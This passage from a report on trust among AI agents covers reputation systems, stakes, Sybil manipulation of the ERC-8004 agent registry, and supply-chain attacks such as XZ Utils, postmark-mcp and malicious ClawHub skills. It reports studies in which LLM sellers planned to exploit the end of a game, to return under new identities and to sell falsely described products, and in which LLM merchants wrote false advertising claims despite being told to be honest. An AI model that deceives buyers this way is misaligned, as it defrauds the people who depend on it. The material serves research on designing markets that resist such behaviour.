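One defence is to make ratings depend on something an attacker cannot copy for free, such as payments from real customers. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes ratings that trace payments between buyers and providers, starting from those the buyer already trusts. One of its methods treats the payments as a network of pipes and measures how much could flow to a provider. An attacker then gains nothing by adding fake accounts if they all connect to the real market through the same narrow pipe.

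Ramji and colleagues simulated attacks using 157 days of payment records. Manipulating the ratings cost 20 per cent of the total spending of the 813 buyers in the test, and was about 23 times harder than manipulating a standard method that relies on similarities between buyers. But the 66 million payments in the records were worth only $6.1 million, or about nine cents each. Where buyers spend so little, an attacker might be willing to pay 20 per cent of their spending for a chance to steal one valuable document.

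### Collusive praise and false complaints

Separate parties can also collude by praising one another. Harz and Boman describe a system in which agents build a reputation by collecting signed statements from satisfied partners, and warn that colluders could sign for each other. Requiring proof of payment helps only a little, because two accomplices can pass the same $200 back and forth and lose only the transaction fees. EigenTrust and *Anduin* limit this by giving little weight to praise from groups with few links to trusted participants.

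False complaints do the most damage to agents with short records, because under the beta formula a complaint, true or false, lowers an agent's score less the longer its good record is.

A system can discount reports from witnesses who have been wrong before, as TRAVOS does, but this also slows its response to true complaints. Kerr and Cohen blame this caution for part of TRAVOS's poor results in a market where every buyer told the truth.

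Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, forgive a certain level of complaints and penalise only the excess:

penalty = c × (1 + λr) × (D − τ), or zero if D is below τ

Here D is the share of a seller's customers who complain and τ is the share that the platform forgives, about 7.5 per cent in the tests. The seller's reputation, r, runs from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity of the penalty. With λ at 3.6, the penalty for the same complaints is 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with a reputation of zero. Yang and colleagues reason that buyers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully, so each complaint about such a seller is a sign of more hidden cheating.

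In the simulated market, honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 96 per cent under the beta formula. But the complaints against them were all honest mistakes. A group of rivals could push the rate above 7.5 per cent, and the rule would then punish the best-rated sellers most.

### Language models as sellers

Lei and colleagues tested whether LLM agents would find the weaknesses that Kerr and Cohen had described, using a market in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, played both buyers and sellers. They asked the sellers about their plans before the sellers acted. Every seller planned to exploit the end of the game, and 63 per cent planned to return under a new identity. Only 23 per cent planned to use small sales to prepare for a large fraud. These figures measure intentions, and asking an agent about cheating may itself prompt it to consider cheating.

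The sellers did cheat in practice. An honest seller earned $4 on a high-quality product, while one that passed off a low-quality product as high-quality earned $6. Lei and colleagues then let sellers back a claim with an $8 stake, which a buyer could win by showing that the claim was false. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, a cheating seller expects to earn 6 − 8p dollars, so honesty earns more when p is above a quarter. Fraudulent sales fell from 46 to 14 on average over five runs. When Lei and colleagues told sellers that a price war was cutting their profits, the stakes made little difference to the amount of fraud. The stakes also work only if buyers can see the true quality after the purchase.

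LLM sellers may also fail to respond to a penalty that would deter a strategic agent. In Yang and colleagues' market, LLM merchants wrote advertisements for real products. Under competitive pressure, 63 to 80 per cent of the claims they added were false, despite instructions to be honest. Lower ratings reduced their sales but hardly changed what they wrote. They became more honest only when the software also showed them a note after each drop in their score, suggesting that they reconsider their recent behaviour. When the merchants kept this lesson in memory, the share of false claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for two open models, and by 17 and 34 points for two closed ones.

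The merchants were willing to lie to make sales, but did not realize on their own that lying was losing them sales. Newer models than the ones in this test, such as GPT-4.1-mini, may make the connection unaided. Until they do, a platform that relies on deterrence also needs the merchant's principal to remind the merchant that lying reduces sales. The ratings still protected buyers, because sellers with low ratings sold less.

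### When a better reputation makes cheating pay

Reputation can fail even if every rating is genuine and every cheat loses its reputation. Gatta and colleagues point out that a better reputation brings an agent more business, which raises both its future income and the amount it can steal today. In their model, an agent chooses in each period between working honestly and stealing what customers have entrusted to it. If it steals, it must start again with almost no reputation.

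The volume of business, v, depends on the agent's average rating and on how long and well established its record is, each scored from 0 to 1. In the numerical examples, v is the square root of the product of these two scores. An agent with a rating of 0.9 and a record score of 0.1 therefore has a volume of 0.3. If its record score rises to 0.9 and its rating stays the same, its volume rises to 0.9.

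| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Share of the volume that the agent can steal | 0.70 |
| f | Share of the volume that it earns as an honest fee | 0.06 |
| κS | Stake it forfeits by cheating, as a share of the volume | 0 or 0.30 |
| a | Cost per period of tying up each unit of stake | 0.03 |
| κR | Fixed cost of starting again | 0.05 |
| β | Weight the agent gives to income one period later | 0.90 |

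A cheat gains (θ − κS)v − κR in the current period. An honest agent earns fv minus the cost of its stake, aκSv. Cheating therefore pays better immediately whenever

[θ − f − κS(1 − a)]v − κR > 0

This leaves out the honest agent's spending on quality. Including it would make cheating look even better. For a volume of 0.9 and no stake, the left side is 0.64 × 0.9 − 0.05, or 0.53. With a 30 per cent stake, it is 0.349 × 0.9 − 0.05, or 0.26. Cheating is the better choice in both cases. It would take a stake of about 61 per cent to make honesty the better choice at every volume.

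This comparison ignores what the agent's reputation will earn in later periods. The full comparison adds the discounted value of the agent's future business to each side. An honest agent keeps its reputation, while one that cheats starts again with a volume of 0.01.

The calculation is simplest if reputations hardly change from one period to the next. An honest agent then earns the same profit in every period, and with a discount factor β of 0.9, these profits are together worth ten times one period's profit. An agent that cheats gets the stolen money, pays to start again and earns almost nothing afterwards.

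| Volume | Stake | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | None | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | None | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 0.3 | 30 per cent | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 30 per cent | 0.46 | 0.31 |

Without a stake, the agent with the thin record stays honest and the one with the long record cheats. Behaviour switches from honesty to cheating at a volume of about 0.45. A buyer who chose the best-established agent would therefore choose the one with the most reason to cheat. With the 30 per cent stake, both agents do better by staying honest. A stake of 8 per cent would be just enough in this example, because the loss of future income provides the rest of the deterrent.

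Gatta and colleagues also solved the full decision by computer, letting reputations change slowly, and found the same pattern. Without a stake, the temptation to cheat rose with reputation and some agents did best by cheating, while with a 30 per cent stake none did. When reputations changed much faster, temptation no longer rose steadily with reputation. Cheating was generally worthwhile in fewer situations if it forced the agent to start afresh than if the agent kept part of its record.

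Even a stake that prevents cheating ties up money, which makes future business less profitable. Honest agents then have less reason to invest in their reputation and may provide lower quality. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating.

The same formulas show when reputation can discipline a strategic agent without any stake. Each row below changes one number in the example.

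| Change | Volume above which cheating pays |
|---|---|
| None | 0.45 |
| Starting again costs twice as much (κR = 0.10) | 0.95 |
| A new identity gets half the maximum business at once | Any volume |
| The agent cares more about the future (β = 0.95) | Never |
| The agent cares less about the future (β = 0.80) | 0.12 |
| The agent can steal less (θ = 0.50) | Never |

Reputation therefore works best when re-entry is expensive, a new reputation takes a long time to build, the agent expects to stay in business, and there is little to steal at any one time. The third row shows why newcomers must earn trust before they get large jobs. If buyers gave them large jobs straight away, an agent could steal in every period under a new name.

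The translation job fails to meet at least the last of these conditions. A competitor offers $8,000 for the takeover terms, as much as the translator earns in fees from 40 jobs. Even if the sale were certain to be discovered and to end the translator's business, its future fees would outweigh the offer only if it valued each job at more than 97.5 per cent of the one before. If the sale would probably stay secret, the translator could take the $8,000 and keep most of its future fees.

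## Reputation records in practice: agent registries and software supply chains

Most of the evidence that strategic agents can exploit reputation comes from models and simulated markets. Since January 2026, researchers have also been able to study real records from ERC-8004, a standard for listing and rating software agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, where anyone can read every entry. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xihan Xiong and colleagues analysed the entries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and concluded that a buyer could not rely on the ratings.

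Reputation can be abused without fake ratings. Some suppliers of software components have built a record of genuine work and then used it to get harmful code onto other people's machines.

### How the registries work

ERC-8004 defines three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes what the agent does and how to reach it. The Reputation Registry stores feedback entries, each with the reviewer's blockchain address, a number, and up to two tags for what the number measures. An entry can also link to a file with details such as proof of payment. The Validation Registry would store the results of independent checks, for example by a validator that repeats the agent's work. Xiong and colleagues found no working copy of it on the three main networks, so a buyer there could rely only on the ratings.

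Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, explains that agents are likely to start trading on blockchains before they trade through banks, because a program can control a blockchain wallet without a bank's identity checks. Without those checks, one person can also open thousands of wallets and rate an agent from each.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
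| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback that came from them | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

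The three blockchains together had 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 feedback records. Only about 12,000 agents had both a valid file and a declared service, and a declared service may not be running. On Ethereum, 53 per cent of agents had never linked to a file. The same description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", was used for 49,187 agents, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain.

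Empty entries are not necessarily fraudulent. An owner may reserve a number before the agent is ready, and some platforms register agents in bulk for their users. One account transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 agents to separate addresses. But owners who added a file later usually did so within a day, so an entry that stays empty for longer will probably never have a working agent.

Few agents had any reputation to consult. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David examined Ethereum up to 9 June 2026 and found that about 95 per cent of agents had no recorded clients and that agents rarely rated one another. A reader replied that agents might be dealing with each other without recording it on the blockchain, and OB-David agreed that this was possible, particularly on Ethereum, where recording anything is expensive. Unrecorded dealings would still leave a buyer with no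 ratings to consult.

### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

The Reputation Registry does not give agents an official score. It has a function that returns the plain average of an agent's ratings, and whoever calls the function chooses which reviewers and tags to include. Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that such an average must meet before a buyer can trust it:

1. The ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
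2. A small number of hostile ratings cannot move the average far.
3. Each rating comes from a real dealing between the reviewer and the agent.
4. Manipulating the average costs more than the manipulator could gain.

The ratings fail the first condition because the standard lets reviewers record almost any quantity. Some scores run from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100. On Base, 730 entries report an agent's revenue, typically around 1,600. Averaging a rating of 4 out of 5 with a revenue entry of 1,600 gives 802. Averaging only entries with the same tag does not solve this. Among 19 Ethereum entries tagged "review", half were 4 or lower and the highest was 100, so reviewers evidently used two different scales for the same tag.

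The third condition fails because the registry accepts a rating from any address except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators, and requires no evidence that the reviewer ever used the agent. Between 98.7 and 100 per cent of the feedback, depending on the blockchain, came with neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task. Because reviewers might have paid without saying so, Xiong and colleagues also checked the payment history of reviewers on Base and found that only 6.2 per cent had ever sent a payment of the kind that agents commonly use. Of the 28,592 rated agents on Base, 11,800 had no link to a file, so it is unclear what their reviewers could have been rating.

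### One rating against 1,552

An average is easy to distort if a rating can take any value. Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and an attacker wants to change the average to t. A single new rating is enough:

new rating = (n + 1) × t − n × m

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9. An attacker could bring that average down to zero with one new rating of 1,553 × 0 − 1,552 × 99.9, or about −155,000. The registry would record this rating because it accepts values as low as −10³⁸. The same formula can be used to raise an average. An agent whose only rating is 20 can reach an average of 95 with one new rating of 170.

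A long honest record normally protects an agent against a false complaint, as under the beta formula, but here it provides almost no protection because the attacker only has to enter a larger number. The agent would need more than 10³⁶ ratings before the registry's limit stopped the attacker from entering a large enough number.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop this attack, because one rating of zero would lower the average only from 99.9 to 99.84. But an attacker could cheaply submit more fake ratings. Pulling the average below 90 would take 171 zeros, which would cost 46 cents at the median price on Base. Switching from an average to a median would force the attacker to outnumber the honest reviewers, but that would still cost only about $4.19.

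Most agents have far fewer ratings than this one. Even with a ceiling of 100, the median agent on each blockchain needed only one perfect rating to reach an average of 90, and between 68 and 88 per cent of agents needed no more than five. The median cost of the manipulation in the table is therefore the fee for recording one rating.

Xiong and colleagues tested the fourth condition by comparing this cost with the money that agents had received. The median agent on Base with at least one payment traceable to it had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a fake rating. This shows that manipulation is cheap, but not that it is profitable, because an attacker usually cannot take everything an agent earns. Most of these agents may have nothing worth stealing. But if one $0.0027 rating helped a dishonest translator obtain a $20,000 document, the attacker's profit would be very large.

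### Reviewers with a common source of money

A new wallet needs a little money to pay its first fees. Xiong and colleagues traced the source of each reviewer's first money and flagged reviewers that shared one. This can flag innocent people, since two strangers may fund their wallets from the same exchange or receive their wallets from the same platform. The percentages in the table are therefore better read as estimates of coordination than as counts of proven fakes.

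The behaviour of the largest groups is less ambiguous. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 were never used again. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common source of money wrote 21,863 entries about only 312 agents. These entries make up 74 per cent of the feedback on that blockchain.

Sybil attacks usually aim to improve a reputation, and on Ethereum the flagged feedback raised scores. Where an agent had both flagged and other feedback, removing the flagged feedback lowered its score by a median of 11 points. On BNB Smart Chain, removing it raised the median score by 9 points, because most of the entries from the largest group were scores of 70. These reviewers' motive cannot be determined from the data, but they gave the same few scores to long lists of agents, so they may have been trying to make the registry look busy or to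 earn a reward for activity.

Reviewers who claimed to have paid were no more reliable. On Base, 770 entries included what reviewers called proof of payment, and 92.6 per cent of these came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among entries with no evidence. The registry does not check the proof. Almost all the payment references that Xiong and colleagues could look up led to real transfers, but these went into an escrow account that many agents shared, so it was impossible to confirm which agent had been paid.

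### What the standard leaves to others

The standard's designers never claimed that the raw average would be safe to use. In their first draft of *ERC-8004*, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) expected most scoring to happen outside the blockchain. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, acknowledges that Sybil attacks remain possible. Its stated aim is to make feedback public in a common format so that others can build services that score agents and judge reviewers. In the online discussion of *ERC-8004*, a contributor similarly argued against a compulsory deposit on the grounds that no single design would suit every kind of agent.

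This division of labour is reasonable because a buyer of weather data and a buyer of legal translations need different scores, and a formula fixed in the standard would give attackers a stable target. Some scoring services already exist. Helixa, for example, ignores the registry's average and calculates its own score for agents on Base. But a scoring service has to work with the feedback the registry recorded. If the registry never checked whether a reviewer had bought anything, the service may have no way to find out.

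The standard has changed in ways that made some attacks easier. Both drafts required an agent that accepted a job to authorise the customer to leave feedback, and the later draft also limited scores to between 0 and 100. The contracts now in use have neither rule, so honest critics and attackers alike can leave feedback without the agent's permission. The score limit would have prevented the attack that used a rating of −155,000, and the authorisation rule would have blocked complaints from strangers. However, under the authorisation rule, an agent could have refused to authorise any customer it expected to complain, and it could still have authorised a hundred wallets of its own.

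However, the registry now calculates an average rating only if the caller names the reviewers to include. This usefully encourages callers to be selective, but the registry will also supply a list of everyone who has rated the agent, and a careless programmer can submit that list unfiltered.

In October 2026, Xiong and colleagues were still recommending changes for the next revision of the standard. They want each tag to have a fixed scale and a summary that uses a median or ignores extreme values. They would limit how much one reviewer can contribute, since a single reviewer on Base had rated the same agent up to 1,181 times. They would also tie each rating to a payment or task that anyone can verify, make influence more expensive when more is at stake, and treat wallets funded from the same source as one reviewer.

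Other developers have been working on additions to the ratings. *ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026), a companion standard that is now final, sets out how specialist firms can check a registered agent's code, website and wallet. In June 2026, contributors to *ERC-8004*'s forum proposed labelling each entry in the Validation Registry with the kind of check it reports, so that a validator's opinion is not mistaken for proof of which software ran. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* is a proposal to link an agent's identities on different blockchains and to keep penalties in force after the agent removes a link. At present, an agent's record on one blockchain is almost no guide to its record on another. Among 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the correlation between the two scores was 0.05.

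### Moltbook's 17,000 owners

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, shows that a count of identities can mean little. Its agents post, vote on one another's posts and collect points called karma. Within days, the site advertised 1.5 million agents.

Researchers at the security company Wiz found that the site's database was open to anyone who knew where to look. In a report published on 2 February, they traced the 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. Gal Nagli of Wiz said his agent had registered 500,000 accounts, because the site did not limit how quickly anyone could create them. If all of those were in the total, the other owners had about 59 agents each on average.

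Given these numbers, a thousand votes on Moltbook could have come from one person, and the site had no reliable way to tell an agent from a human with a script. The extra accounts were not necessarily all fake, since a person may have good reasons to run several agents.

The open database contained the secret keys that let agents log in. Anyone who copied a key could have posted as that agent, even if it was one of those with the most karma. The company fixed the flaw within hours of hearing from Wiz. Until then, nobody could tell from an agent's reputation, even one earned honestly, who was using its account.

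### XZ Utils: two years of useful work

The fake reviewers on Base needed only a few seconds to do their work. The person or group behind the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning a position of trust in XZ Utils, a set of free compression programs that most versions of Linux include. Lasse Collin had maintained the project for years, largely alone and without pay. The programmer Russ Cox later reconstructed the attack from public mailing lists and code:

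- **October 2021:** Jia Tan sends a first, harmless contribution.
- **April to June 2022:** Two accounts with no other known history, under the names Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, complain about slow progress and press Collin to share control. Collin mentions long-term mental health problems and says that Jia Tan may take on a larger role.
- **December 2022 to March 2023:** Jia Tan begins adding code to the project directly, and then publishes a release.
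- **24 February 2024:** Jia Tan publishes version 5.6.0, which contains a hidden backdoor.
- **9 March 2024:** Version 5.6.1 follows, with changes that make the backdoor harder to notice.
- **29 March 2024:** Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, makes the backdoor public.

On some Linux systems, the backdoor would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands through the standard program for remote logins. Freund discovered it by chance while measuring the performance of a database, when he noticed that failed logins were using too much processing power and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora and a few systems that update quickly, but not the stable versions that most servers use.

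This is the pattern that Reid and colleagues call last-mile betrayal. Jia Tan's contributions were real and Collin had good reason to value them, so a reputation score based on them would have been accurate and high. Fake identities also seem to have helped the attack. Cox and others suspect that the attacker invented Kumar and Ens. If so, the two only had to make an exhausted maintainer feel that he needed help, and did not need to praise Jia Tan.

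### postmark-mcp: fifteen clean versions

In September 2025 the same pattern appeared in a tool made for AI agents. Postmark is a service that companies use to send email. A developer with no connection to Postmark copied the company's code for letting AI agents send email and published it as postmark-mcp on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages.

The security company Koi reported on 25 September that the first fifteen versions were clean. The next, 1.0.16, added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. The emails still reached their intended recipients, so users had no reason to complain. Koi's software detected the change because it monitors changes in packages' behavior between versions.

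According to The Hacker News, a security news site, the developer first uploaded the package on 15 September and released the harmful version two days later, so the fifteen clean versions before it covered only two days. Someone who judged the package by its number of versions would have overestimated its track record. The developer also benefited from Postmark's good name, because users could easily have assumed that Postmark published the package.

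The package had about 1,500 downloads a week. Koi guessed that a fifth of these led to regular use, which would mean about 300 organisations and thousands of copied emails a day. Nobody has measured the real numbers. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but that did not remove it from machines that already had it.

### ClawHub: harmful from the first upload

ClawHub is a marketplace for skills, which are packages of instructions and code that give an OpenClaw agent new abilities. When it opened, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there.

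Koi checked all 2,857 skills on the site and reported on 1 February 2026 that 341 were malicious and that 335 of those seemed to belong to one campaign. Many posed as tools for trading cryptocurrency or summarising videos. Users who followed their instructions first installed an extra program, which on Apple computers stole passwords and other data. Two weeks later the site had more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824.

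Unlike Jia Tan, most of these publishers did not build a record first. They relied on familiar-sounding names, professional descriptions and the fact that the site accepted them. A buyer who insisted on a long and genuine record would have avoided nearly all of them, but also every honest newcomer.

Download counts could not replace such a record. In late January, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a harmless test skill on ClawHub and sent repeated requests to the site, pushing the skill's download count above 4,000 and making it the most downloaded there. Within eight hours, 16 developers in seven countries had run it.

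ClawHub responded by scanning uploads for known malware and letting users report suspicious skills. It also began hiding any skill with more than three reports. This can remove a dangerous skill quickly, but it also lets a rival with four accounts hide a harmless one.

### Different remedies for fake and genuine records

The remedies Xiong and colleagues propose would make fake records much harder to produce. If ERC-8004 required a verified payment for each rating and counted wallets funded from the same source as one, most of the 155,300 records would lose their influence. Accomplices could still pay each other, but they would have to fund their wallets from separate sources.

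None of this would have stopped Jia Tan, who did the work, kept one name throughout and impressed a knowledgeable reviewer. Suppliers can abuse a good record, so their work still needs checking after they have earned trust. A second person could have examined each XZ release before it went out. Comparing the published package with the project's public code would have revealed a file that was only in the package. A company that had kept its agents on version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp would not have sent its emails to a stranger.

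Waiting before installing an update also helps, but it is hard to know how long to wait. Two weeks would have been enough for postmark-mcp, which Koi exposed eight days after the harmful release, but the backdoor in XZ went unnoticed for 34 days. Delay also leaves known security flaws open for longer, and somebody has to run the new version first for problems to show up in use.

These checks do little against fake records. A buyer cannot inspect the code of thousands of registered agents before choosing one, and so needs ratings to narrow the list.

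Agent registries need both kinds of defence, because a rating on ERC-8004 belongs to an agent's number and stays there when the agent changes. The owner can link the number to a different file, which may lead to a different service. The owner can also transfer the number, so someone with bad intentions could buy a good record that another principal earned. Developers have proposed a waiting period before a new file takes effect. A registry could also show which ratings predate the latest change of owner or software. For an LLM agent, though, a change of model or instructions may leave no trace in the file.

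Users' ratings did not expose any of these attacks. Freund noticed slow logins, Koi examined published packages, Wiz found an open database, and Xiong and colleagues followed payments on public ledgers. Each could inspect something the attacker had left visible. Outsiders have nothing comparable to examine when a translation agent runs on its bureau's own servers.

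## Assumed rationality: what incentives can and cannot secure

A buyer may have no contract, shared norm or reliable record to go on, and no way to look inside the bureau's servers. The buyer can still rely on assumed rationality, the expectation that the other party will do whatever best serves its goals. This helps only if honesty serves those goals best. If it does not, the buyer can try to make honesty the better choice by holding back payment or requiring a stake.

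### Encapsulated interest

The political scientist Russell Hardin built an account of trust on a similar expectation. In a 2002 book, excerpted by the digital records research project InterPARES Trust, he writes that one person trusts another who values their relationship and so has their own reasons to consider the first person's interests: "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests". A bureau that expects fifty documents a year from a law firm has such reasons. Assumed rationality is broader, since it also covers a translator that will never deal with the buyer again but wants its deposit back.

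According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, Hardin's account seems to describe reliability rather than trustworthiness. Its example is a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. They can rely on him, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew his reason. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by how a failure would feel, since someone who trusted can be betrayed, while someone who merely relied, as on an alarm clock, can only be disappointed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* raises the question of whether a person who monitors another closely enough still trusts them.

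If trust means relying on another party at the risk of being let down, the buyer's reliance on incentives counts as trust. But the objection still matters in practice, because self-interest protects the buyer's interests only where neglecting them would hurt the translator. The employer in the example can ignore what his staff do not know about. Similarly, a translator could deliver accurate work on time for years to keep a client while secretly saving every document.

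### The repeated sale

The sale without a contract, described earlier, is what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Its four payoffs have standard names:

- **T = 5** for cheating an honest partner
- **R = 3** for each side when both are honest
- **P = 1** for each side when both cheat
- **S = 0** for being honest and getting cheated

Cheating is more profitable in a single sale, but if the two agents expect to trade again, each can adopt a rule called grim trigger, under which it stays honest until the other cheats and then cheats forever.

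Whether this threat works depends on the discount factor, written here as δ, which combines patience with the chance that there will be another round. A translator that values next month's income at 90 per cent of today's, and sees an 80 per cent chance that the client will return, has a δ of 0.72. The two plans are then worth:

honesty = R + δR + δ²R + … = R ÷ (1 − δ)

cheating = T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP ÷ (1 − δ)

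Honesty is worth at least as much as cheating when

δ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P) = (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5

At exactly 0.5, honesty and cheating are each worth 6. At 0.72, honesty is worth 10.7 and cheating 7.6. The threat is credible because a party that expects its partner to cheat gets 1 by cheating too and 0 by being honest. These payoffs also mean that two parties that each expect cheating from the start do best to cheat, so the condition makes honesty possible but not certain.

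Small changes to the situation can raise the threshold or remove it altogether.

| What changes | Lowest δ at which honesty pays |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 |
| The victim notices only one cheat in four | 0.80 |
| The victim notices only one cheat in ten | 0.91 |
| A cheat can return under a new name after two rounds with a payoff of 1 | 0.62 |
| A cheat can return under a new name at once | None is high enough |
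| Both sides know which round is the last | None is high enough |

If the victim notices cheating with probability d, the threshold becomes (T − R) ÷ [(T − R) + d(R − P)], which is 1 ÷ (1 + d) for these payoffs. If buyers trust new identities immediately, a cheat who takes a new one each round can collect 5 every round, while an honest seller collects 3.

If both sides know which sale will be the last, both will cheat from the first. Suppose they know the buyer has exactly ten documents. In the tenth sale, neither side has any future business to lose, so both cheat. What happens in the ninth sale therefore can't change the tenth, so both cheat in the ninth as well, and so on back to the first. This reasoning is called backward induction.

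*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) reaches a milder result by assuming that each player follows grim trigger with the same probability at every point, so no player can plan to cheat only at the end. Cooperation can then last through a game of H rounds if (H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R), which holds for these payoffs when H is at least 3. The assumption might suit a simple program with one fixed policy, but it doesn't suit a strategic agent, which can handle nine documents properly and then sell the tenth.

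### Five premises

The argument from incentives holds only if the buyer knows what the agent wants and the agent reasons well enough to see how to get it. The agent must also value its future, someone must be likely to detect cheating, and the penalty must matter to the agent.

| Premise | Strategic agent | Agent whose goals are unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer knows its goals | Usually, because its principal wants money | No |
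| It reasons competently | Usually, though this also helps it find ways to cheat | It may reason well towards a goal the buyer has not considered |
| It values its future | Only while it plans to stay in business | It may care only about finishing the current task |
| Someone would detect cheating | Probably for a bad translation, probably not for a leak | The same, except that nobody may know what to look for |
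| The penalty matters to it | Yes, up to what it can lose | Perhaps only to its principal |

A buyer can increase what a strategic agent expects to lose by cheating. Offering regular work makes future business with the buyer more valuable to the agent, checking samples of its work makes cheating more likely to be detected, and requiring a stake gives the agent something to lose.

None of these measures is reliable when the agent's goals are unknown, because the buyer cannot tell whether a penalty outweighs a gain that may have nothing to do with money. For example, the translator that posts difficult passages on a public forum may not be trying to avoid penalties.

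Older software agents often avoided this problem. Dignum and Dignum contrast LLM agents with agents built on the belief–desire–intention model. The older agents store their goals explicitly, so a designer can inspect them, but a designer has to infer an LLM agent's goals from its behaviour. They also find that developers of today's agents rarely use mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested parties act as the designer wants. Using it more would help with strategic agents, but a designer who does not know what an agent is trying to achieve cannot confidently choose a reward or penalty.

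### How large a stake must be

A stake deters cheating if

stake × chance of detection > gain from cheating

"Detection" here means that someone notices the breach, traces it to the agent and persuades whoever holds the stake to confiscate it. In the running example, a competitor offers $8,000 for the takeover terms.

| Chance of detection | The stake must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent | $8,000 |
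| 50 per cent | $16,000 |
| 10 per cent | $80,000 |
| 1 per cent | $800,000 |

A much smaller stake is enough to deter bad work. If a translator could take $200 for a worthless text, and buyers would catch it nine times in ten, a stake of $223 is enough. The required stake falls by the value of any future business the translator would lose if caught. A stake also has an advantage over a lawsuit because the money is already set aside, so the cheat cannot move it out of reach.

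Urbano and colleagues, in *Trust and Normative Control in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated penalties of this sort in a market of 80 buyers and 120 suppliers. A supplier that received a better offer could drop an existing customer. Without safeguards, suppliers betrayed customers in 21.7 per cent of such opportunities. When buyers wrote penalties into their contracts, the rate fell to 13.2 per cent. When buyers also chose suppliers by their past conduct, the rate was similar, at 14.3 per cent, with penalties less than half as large. Penalties alone did not reduce failures due to lack of ability, which affected about 26 per cent of contracts with or without them. Urbano and colleagues programmed the suppliers to respond to penalties, so the simulation cannot show that real agents would.

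### Who decides, and what honest agents pay

Someone has to rule on whether an agent cheated, and Harz and Boman worked out a procedure for doing this with agents that sell computing. One agent, chosen at random, solves the problem, and others check the answer. If a checker disagrees, the procedure splits the calculation into smaller and smaller steps until it finds the one in dispute, which is simple enough for a judge to settle. A checker that exposes an error takes the solver's fee, and one that raises a false alarm loses its own fee to the solver.

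More checkers make the system less likely to accept a false answer. If half the agents are dishonest and give the same wrong answer, the chance that the solver and one checker are both dishonest is 25 per cent. With six checkers, the chance that all seven agents are dishonest is 0.8 per cent. In 1,000 simulated runs of each case, the system accepted false answers 28.6 per cent of the time with one checker and never with six.

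Harz and Boman's test problem was multiplying two whole numbers, which any agent can repeat, but repeating a translation would not show whether the translator had leaked the document. Even for arithmetic, they have to assume that the judge is honest, which they admit is a strong assumption in a system meant to do without trust. They pay the judge only its running costs so that it has less to gain from cheating, but this also gives it little reason to investigate a difficult case.

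Honest agents pay for stakes too. Suppose the translator could otherwise earn 6 per cent a year on its money, and must leave $80,000 on deposit for 90 days in case a leak comes to light. It gives up about $1,180 in earnings, almost six times its $200 fee. If the judge also wrongly convicts one honest translator in a thousand, the expected loss is another $80 per job. The translator must charge far more or turn the job down.

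Using one stake for many jobs would spread the cost but weaken the deterrent. A translator holding ten such documents could sell them all for $80,000. If each sale had an independent 10 per cent chance of detection, the chance of at least one discovery would be 65 per cent, so the translator's expected loss from an $80,000 stake would be only about $52,000.

Harz and Boman suggest holding deposits for a single transaction, which ties up less capital but also leaves less time to discover a leak. They also note that the value of deposits in cryptocurrency can change sharply. If the price falls, the deposit may no longer deter anyone, and if it rises, whoever holds the deposits has more reason to steal them. Linking the deposit to an ordinary currency would reduce both risks.

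### Do language models respond to incentives?

A stake or the promise of repeat business has the intended effect only on an agent that responds to it. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the earliest tests, in which GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played ten-round games against one another and against simple programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a program that defected in the first round and cooperated from then on.

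GPT-4 was therefore behaving much like grim trigger, which should deter a strategic partner. But under such a rule, a single mistake, such as a misdirected file, would end a profitable relationship. When Akata and colleagues added one sentence to GPT-4's instructions saying that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again in the third round.

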